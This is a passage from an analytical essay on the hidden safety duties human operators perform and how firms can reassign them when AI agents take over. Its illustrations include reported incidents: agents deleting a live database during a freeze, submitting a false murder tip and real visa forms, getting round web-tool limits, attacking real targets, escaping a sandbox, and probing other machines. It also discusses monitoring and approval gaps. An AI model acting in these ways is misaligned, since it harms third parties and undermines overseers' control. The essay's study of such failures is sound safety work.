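A human administrator would almost certainly have left a live database alone during a freeze, or phoned Lemkin first. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent the rule, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether the rule was still in the agent's working memory. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. An administrator who was unsure about recovery would have read the manual. The agent gave wrong advice, which looks more like missing knowledge combined with a failure to say so.

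An employee who ignored several freezes would probably have lost access to the live data before doing any serious damage. But Lemkin kept using the agent, perhaps because it was otherwise so productive.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour found in its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round a limit in their own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases are forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked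 around the restriction instead of stopping.

In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The instructions, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Claude filled in the page's form and claimed to have seen somebody matching the description, although the page gave none. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it.

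A temporary worker with the same instructions would very likely have skipped that page. Nobody would have thought to add "do not send false tips about murders" to the list of prohibitions, for the same reason that nobody designed the Yokohama train to check that it was going forwards. Claude's training data must contain plenty about why false witness statements are wrong, so it is hard to believe that the model lacked the norm. It may have failed to connect the exercise with the real detectives who would receive the form, or it may have made the connection and carried on because it had been told to complete tasks. The published details are consistent with both explanations.

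The worker might also have admitted the mistake the next morning. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised the company for taking more than two months to tell them. When a person makes such a mistake, somebody knows about it immediately, but nobody knew about this one until an employee or a program searched the records.

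Another case may have begun with a fault that should have made the agents stop. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after their practice environments failed to load. Anthropic does not name the agencies. A clerk whose training website was down would normally tell the trainer and would not practise on the real site.

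Anthropic and Lemkin reported these incidents without saying how many similar tasks went well, so the reports can't be used to calculate an error rate. Human employees also delete databases and send forms to the wrong place.

### Staff who can refuse

Unlike the other duties, refusing to take part and telling someone protect people against the organisation itself. Carrying out a large fraud or an unlawful order usually takes many employees, and any of them can decline or report it. If *n* people are involved and each would object with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 50 people and a 5% chance each, that is 92%. If 50 copies of one model do the same work and all respond alike, the chance stays at about 5%.

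Gradual disempowerment is a broader version of this argument. A 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), describes how economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of their functions. Institutions that run on agents instead of people do not have to keep enough people willing to do the work. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative, so one group can have control of a situation when another has lost it. A perfectly obedient workforce of agents would give its owner more control than any employer has had, at the expense of the people whom reluctant employees used to protect.

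One proposed answer is for developers to build law-following AI, agents that refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. Current agents appear to resist pressure inconsistently. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) tested six leading models on 210 workplace tasks, each containing some temptation or opportunity to do harm. It ran each task under 16 combinations of supervisor, colleagues and memory. A bad supervisor might press the agent to act before getting approval, bad colleagues might present shortcuts as efficient, and a bad memory might record that acting first had worked before. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when none of these influences was bad, 60.1% when two were, and 50.3% when all three were.

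Human refusal may never have been such a reliable safeguard, because the 92% figure depends on people deciding independently. Employees of the same company share a boss, a culture and a fear of losing their jobs. If those influences make everyone respond alike, 50 people protect the public no better than one. Uniformity can also be an advantage, since a model that refuses fraud 99% of the time would do so everywhere it was used, including in companies where no employee would have dared to refuse.

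It is harder to settle what an agent should refuse and who should decide. An order that looks improper in a single email may look lawful to someone who knows the background. If the developer decides, its idea of impropriety would apply to every customer at once.

The risks are greater when an agent can report suspected wrongdoing. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 might contact the authorities or lock a user out if testers gave it suitable tools, told it to take initiative and showed it apparent wrongdoing. O'Reilly, in an article on whistle-blowing models, objected that false positives would harm innocent people. False reports could outnumber correct ones even if an agent rarely flagged innocent cases. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves real wrongdoing, and an agent reports 90% of those cases and only one in 1,000 innocent ones. In a million tasks, it would make 90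 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones.

An agent that wrongly refuses an order does much less harm than one that wrongly reports it to an outsider, because the person who gave the order can explain, ask somebody else or do the job by hand. Like a good employee, the agent could also raise a concern with that person, or with somebody inside the organisation whose job is to hear it, before anyone considers telling an outsider. This would preserve a fair part of the check that human workers provided, though not in a company whose leadership is the problem.

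### Adding a check where there was none

Comparing AI agents with attentive, principled employees overstates how careful the employees are. In many small firms, one tired person does the accounts and nobody checks them. An agent can read every invoice as thoroughly in the evening as in the morning, and it has probably learned more about invoice fraud than the bookkeeper has.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that language models in laboratories should be judged by how much safer a laboratory becomes when a model checks for hazards alongside a person. The paper responds to another team, which found that language models failed to reach 70% accuracy in identifying hazards and concluded that they were unsafe to use in laboratories. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and a model notices 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3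 = 6%. Under the same assumption, if an exhausted researcher on a night shift notices half the hazards, adding the model cuts the misses from 50% to 15%. Radpour also cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

The laboratory figures are illustrations, and they assume that the researcher and the model miss hazards independently. It helps that people and models fail for different reasons, such as boredom in people and, in models, confusion caused by a misleading summary of last week's work. But Radpour acknowledges that people may defer to the model, and then their misses coincide. If the researcher relies on the model and catches only a third of the hazards it misses, the benefit in the first example disappears, because together they miss 0.3 × ⅔, or 20%, the same share the researcher misses alone. False alarms could also make the researcher less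 willing to listen, although Radpour regards them as mere friction.

The argument supports giving people an extra check, but it gives much less support for replacing them. On the same figures, the laboratory misses 20% of hazards with the researcher alone, 30% with the model alone and 6% with both. Using both still carries risks. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 8,356 scenarios in which agents could cause trouble in office jobs. Of these, 21% concerned workers losing their skills or their ability to oversee the agent, mostly where agents assist people. Workers in ten kinds of job found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but the share of scenarios does not show how often such losses happen.

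Still, the case for using agents is strong in the many tasks that nobody currently checks. If a firm used to catch no suspicious payments, an agent that catches half of them is an improvement, even though it would fail most tests of unstated requirements.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Supporters of agents can point to how well models answer questions about proper conduct, and critics can point to the deleted database. The two are compatible, because knowing a norm and acting on it are separate abilities, and researchers can test them separately:

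1. Ask the model, outside any task, whether the action would be acceptable.
2. Put the model in the situation and see what it does.
3. Repeat the task with the relevant rule or fact in plain view.

If the model gives the wrong answer at the first step, it lacks the norm. If it answers correctly but behaves properly only at the third step, it either lacked a fact or did not look for one. If it answers correctly and has the facts but still does the wrong thing, more information will not help.

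The violations in Ying and colleagues' ten tasks belong to the second group, since restoring the limits eliminated every violation. Many of the failures on the simulated phone also belong to it, because the agents could have found out but did not. Better checking habits would help with both.

The third group is more troubling. The clearest example is a security test from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, replayed the scenario for its own October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often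 said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

Anthropic had looked into similar incidents the month before and found both kinds of problem. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. The first problem is like that of the clerk who mistakes the real visa website for the training one. Luo and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by a lack of knowledge, because each task stayed the same and only the pressure around it changed.

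People also fail in this way. Most employees who cut a corner could recite the rule they broke. To find out how much a company loses by replacing people with agents, researchers would have to give experienced employees the same tasks, instructions and pressure as the agents, and let both groups stop and ask questions.

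## Giving each duty a new holder

A company that has found its operators' hidden duties must then decide what to do about each one. It can remove the hazard, build the duty into the machine, give the duty to a named person, limit where the system works, or openly accept the loss. Removing the hazard is usually best, for the same reason that engineers prefer design changes to procedures, but it is often impossible or too expensive.

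### How to test each option

A hazard remains if harm can still follow when the operator's cue appears and nobody responds. It makes sense to check this for every hazard the duty covered, because one habit may guard against several. Platform barriers, for example, keep people off the track but don't stop the crush at the foot of the stairs that an attendant used to prevent.

If the machine takes over the duty, somebody has to present it with the cue in realistic conditions and check how it responds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching debris in space. Researchers injected faults in simulation and on a physical testbed, and software monitors detected them. But some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware. The number of trials also matters, as it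 does with the errors planted to test supervisors. A perfect score in 300 independent trials suggests that the machine misses fewer than one cue in 100.

Each duty needs a named person who receives the cue, understands it, and has the time, authority and working control to act on it. Buncefield's supervisors had an emergency stop button that nobody had connected, so a drill should continue until the equipment stops. The evidence that a duty will be carried out also depends on who holds it. Fenn and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump that is safe only in the routine use its designers assumed. In a hospital, the evidence is procedures and audits showing that staff follow them. At home, the patient or a parent has to keep to routine use, so the evidence is training material and records of regular check-ups.

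Limiting where a system works creates a new duty to detect when it reaches those limits. Koopman and Widen point out that refusing to start a journey in bad conditions is not enough, because a downpour can begin on a day with a sunny forecast. The system also needs a safe response for when it is outside its limits. Engineers working on a mine-inspection drone, another of Farrell and colleagues' cases, wanted it to retrace its path and land if it lost its signal.

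Accepting a loss openly means writing down the hazard, how often the company expects harm, who would suffer it, who agreed to accept the risk, and what observation would lead the company to reconsider. The acceptance is open only if the people exposed to the risk had a say or could at least find out. A manager who accepts a risk to customers to save the company money has not accepted it openly if the customers never hear of it.

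### An agent replaces a database administrator

Suppose an online shop gives its database administrator's work to an AI agent. Before she leaves, the shop interviews her, watches her work for a month and finds seven duties missing from the agent's instructions. The details in the table are invented.

| Cue | Action | Old holder | New holder | Evidence that it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
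| Somebody asks for live data to be deleted | Ring the data's owner first | Administrator | The data's owner, because the agent's account has no permission to delete | Each month a tester tries to delete a dummy table from the agent's account | The shop restores a backup and loses up to a day's orders |
| A backup finishes but is oddly small | Restore it on a spare machine and look | Administrator | A separate program that restores every backup and counts the records | A tester plants a damaged backup four times a year | The shop finds out only when it needs the backup |
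| A change is due just before a public holiday | Hold it until staff are back | Administrator | The release system, which blocks changes on dates that the operations manager enters | A tester submits a harmless change on a blocked date | The engineer on call reverses the change |
| A server that was there yesterday has gone | Ask before looking elsewhere | Administrator | Network rules that confine the agent to its own database, and an engineer who answers its questions | Replays of past cases with a server missing | An alert reaches the engineer, who cuts off the agent's access |
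| The warehouse rings to say that stock figures look wrong | Stop the nightly import and check | Administrator, whose number the warehouse had | The engineer on call, with a published number and a stop control | An unannounced drill that ends when the import stops | The shop sells goods it does not have |
| It is Sunday night | Restart the server | Administrator | Nobody, because the shop drops the duty | Eight weeks without a restart and no rise in memory use | A memory alarm prompts a restart |
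| A director orders her to destroy records that a court has asked for | Refuse, and say so if anybody asks | Administrator | Nobody can take this over in full | None | The records are gone, unless somebody outside the shop has a copy |

In July 2026, OpenAI described a real case similar to that of the missing server. An agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and started logging in to other live machines. It reached some that belonged to its own user and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards had, but it missed this case and others, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. The shop therefore has reason to rely mainly on network rules, which work even when a monitor misses what the agent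 is doing.

The backup check has to be independent of the agent. If the agent made the backups and also reported on them, one mistake could spoil both, as happened on the Cambrian line. So the shop uses a separate program to count the records in the restored copy.

The Sunday restart is the duty to drop. The administrator started it because an old version of the database software slowly used up memory, which the supplier has since fixed. But her weekly restart also showed that the server could start again. If the shop stops restarting the server, it may discover only after a power cut that the server can't start. Two planned restarts a year, during working hours, would preserve most of that benefit.

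Nobody can fully take over the duty of refusing the director. The agent might refuse, but a director who can change its instructions or switch to another model can get around the refusal. Another employee can refuse only if the order has to go through them. The administrator could also be questioned in court and punished for what she did, which gave her a reason to refuse. Habli, Lawton and colleagues call it a "responsibility gap" when the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible are missing, and a "liability gap" when the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing. Replacing the administrator with an agent could create both.

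The shop can still reduce the hazard by storing copies with an outside firm that takes no orders from the directors. It can't properly accept the remaining loss on its own, because the directors who would sign the acceptance are the people the duty guarded against. An auditor or regulator would have to insist that such orders go through a person.

### What existing methods ask for

Engineers who build autonomous machines already have methods for arguing that they are safe. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out a process developed at the University of York. Engineers do the following:

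1. Define what the machine will do by itself, and in what surroundings.
2. Look for hazardous scenarios in its decisions and in its interactions with those surroundings.
3. Write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the machine must operate to keep these scenarios under control.
4. Turn the concept into requirements and a design, and manage the failures the design could introduce.
5. Show that the machine recognises when it is outside its intended surroundings, moves in and out of them safely, and keeps risk low in the meantime.
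6. Verify that the machine meets its requirements.

SACE also calls for a separate argument for believing that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. That argument is a good place to present the results of a search for hidden duties. Without such a search, the process could easily miss these duties, because it starts from a concept of the new machine. A duty of the former operator is included only if an analyst happens to recognise it in one of the machine's scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues exclude safety management during operation from their guidance and assume that somebody else has defined "sufficiently safe".

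UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, goes further on both discovery and operation. According to Koopman and Widen, it gives the people who write a safety case extensive lists of prompts to make them consider exceptional conditions. Prompts suit hidden duties because it is easier to recognise a driver's forgotten task on a list than to think of it unaided. The standard also requires companies to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road, and to learn from what happens there. Its weakness is that it gives the people who write a safety case a good deal of freedom to decide what "safe" means.

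Koopman and Widen list four jobs that engineers have traditionally left to the driver: coping with an unpredictable world, staying within operating limits, fitting in with everyone else on the road, and respecting legal and ethical constraints. They propose redefining acceptable safety so that a system qualifies only if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint can be a cap on total risk or any other limit set by the people the system affects.

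This makes room for duties whose benefit nobody can calculate, such as the number of lives a driver saves by keeping clear of a fire. A company can adopt a rule that its taxis leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with flashing lights is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates. Another rule might keep taxis off a road where one of them is already stuck. Koopman and Widen also remove the phrase about a given operating environment from the definition of a safety case, so a company could no longer limit its argument to easy conditions and leave somebody else to keep the vehicle in them. The company could still give a person that job if it included that arrangement in its safety case.

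Under the proposal, somebody still has to think of a constraint before anyone can check it. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't foresee every constraint, partly because some will depend on court cases that haven't happened yet, so their definition of safety engineering covers the system's whole life.

Specialists disagree about whether a safety case is the right tool once a system is in use. Fenn and colleagues cite the engineers Acfield and Weaver, who prefer bowtie diagrams and regular checks that each barrier against an accident is intact. They also cite Hayes, who found that operational managers rarely think in terms of risk and concentrate on following rules and maintaining barriers. Fenn and colleagues reply that staff who see only a list of barriers don't know what each one contributes. They would show operators the parts of the safety argument that concern them and link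 those parts to the design. At the online shop, the engineer on call would then see why the stock import needs a stop control, without having to read about backups.

### Safety cases for AI models

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea, though mostly for their own decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. By July 2026 several leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

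OpenAI moved faster after its own accident. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped its isolated environment during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

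In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company combines several kinds of safeguard between training and release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards, which does some of the work of a safety case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, sets out the stages:

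- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm.
- When employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, on software that blocks dangerous actions, and on monitoring.
- Before public release, the company runs more safety tests, including automated attacks on its most advanced models, and outsiders test the most capable ones. After release, it also looks for users who misuse the model.

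An incident in September shows why the person who holds a duty also needs the means to perform it. An agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the job included no way to stop it. That limit does not include the time a person takes to decide.

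Outsiders have also started to check such claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is closer to a railway's independent assessor than anything AI companies had in 2024. But the field is still immature, and Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general an unsolved problem.

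### What developers pass on to their customers

Railways receive application conditions from their suppliers, but the online shop gets much less from the developer of its agent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* excludes companies that build products on a model from its definition of a developer, so under its proposal they would not have to explain anything. The measures for public release that 日本時事新聞 lists are all steps for OpenAI or outside testers, not rules that a customer must keep for the safety argument to hold.

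OpenAI sets conditions of this kind for its own staff. Employees who use its programming agent, Codex, generally must also use Auto-Review, a tool that judges whether an action looks risky and, if so, returns it to the employee. If OpenAI considers Auto-Review necessary for its own engineers, a customer who runs a similar agent without it would want to know what it adds.

An application condition tells a well-meaning customer how to keep a particular safety claim true. Usage policies are a poor substitute because they mostly forbid harmful uses of a model. A condition for the shop might read: "The operations manager must make sure that every summary of the agent's work includes the limits on its authority, because agents break those limits far more often when the summary omits them." Like a good railway condition, it names the person responsible and gives the reason. Ying and colleagues'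 experiments with shortened histories already provide the evidence for it.

AI developers have had good reasons not to simply copy the railways. A signalling supplier has a few customers with engineers and an assessor, whereas an AI developer may have millions, many of whom will never read a list of conditions. The developer also can't foresee every use customers will find for an agent. And a company could use conditions to shift blame to its customers, just as some signalling suppliers write a condition to avoid repairing a fault. A sensible compromise would be to build most conditions into the product as default settings and write down only the few that a customer has to meet by other means.

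AI models also change far more often than signalling equipment. If the developer replaces the model behind the shop's agent, last month's drill is weak evidence about how the new one will behave. A railway would treat this as a change to the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide safety-argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, including one for systems that change over time. That template requires an argument that each agreed change is adequate and that engineers implement and deploy it correctly. A simple version for the shop would require the developer to announce every new model and a tester to repeat the checks in the table before the agent uses it. The permissions and network rules would still protect the shop in the meantime, since they don't depend on the model.

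### Paperwork, clicking and delay

A register of duties can become a document that people fill in and forget, a problem safety cases have had for years. The Nimrod Review of 2009, which followed the loss of a British military aircraft and its crew, criticised safety cases for box-ticking at the expense of managing risk. One response, which Fenn and colleagues build on, was to separate the argument about risk from the argument about complying with standards, so that a lot of material on compliance can't hide the lack of an argument about risk.

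As another remedy, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a safety case should list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it, with an answer to each. They also suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. For the shop's backup check, a defeater might be that the restored copy has the right number of records but the wrong contents. A register with a dated test on every line is also harder to fake than a list of intentions, because anyone can see which tests nobody has run. These measures don't help if managers don't want to know the results.

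Approval steps have a similar weakness. Suppose the shop's agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The approver sees a harmful one about every ten weeks, after approving nearly 2,000 good ones, and will probably have stopped reading the requests by then. If the shop requires approval only for steps that nobody can undo, there may be two requests a day. If the harmful request is still among them, it is now one in 100, and the approver has time to call somebody. A filter like Auto-Review can also reduce the number of requests, but the approver will never see the harmful actions it allows.

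Delay is the most serious drawback of searching for hidden duties when automation would save lives. Suppose driverless taxis would cut a city's road injuries from 1,000 a year to 200 but add two injuries a year to children at school buses. If the search delayed the taxis by a month, about 67 more people would be hurt. Preventing the two extra injuries each year would take more than 30 years to make up for that. On these figures, the city should let the taxis start, keep them away from school buses, and continue the search while they run.

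That argument depends on knowing that the taxis are so much safer, and nobody knows that until they have driven millions of miles. A company that skips the search because of a forecast may be wrong about both the 200 and the two. Even if the forecast were right, Koopman and Widen would treat the children's protection as a constraint that safety gains elsewhere can't offset.

The online shop has much less reason to hurry. Keeping its administrator for another three months costs it her salary for that time, and she can watch the agent work and explain what it gets wrong.
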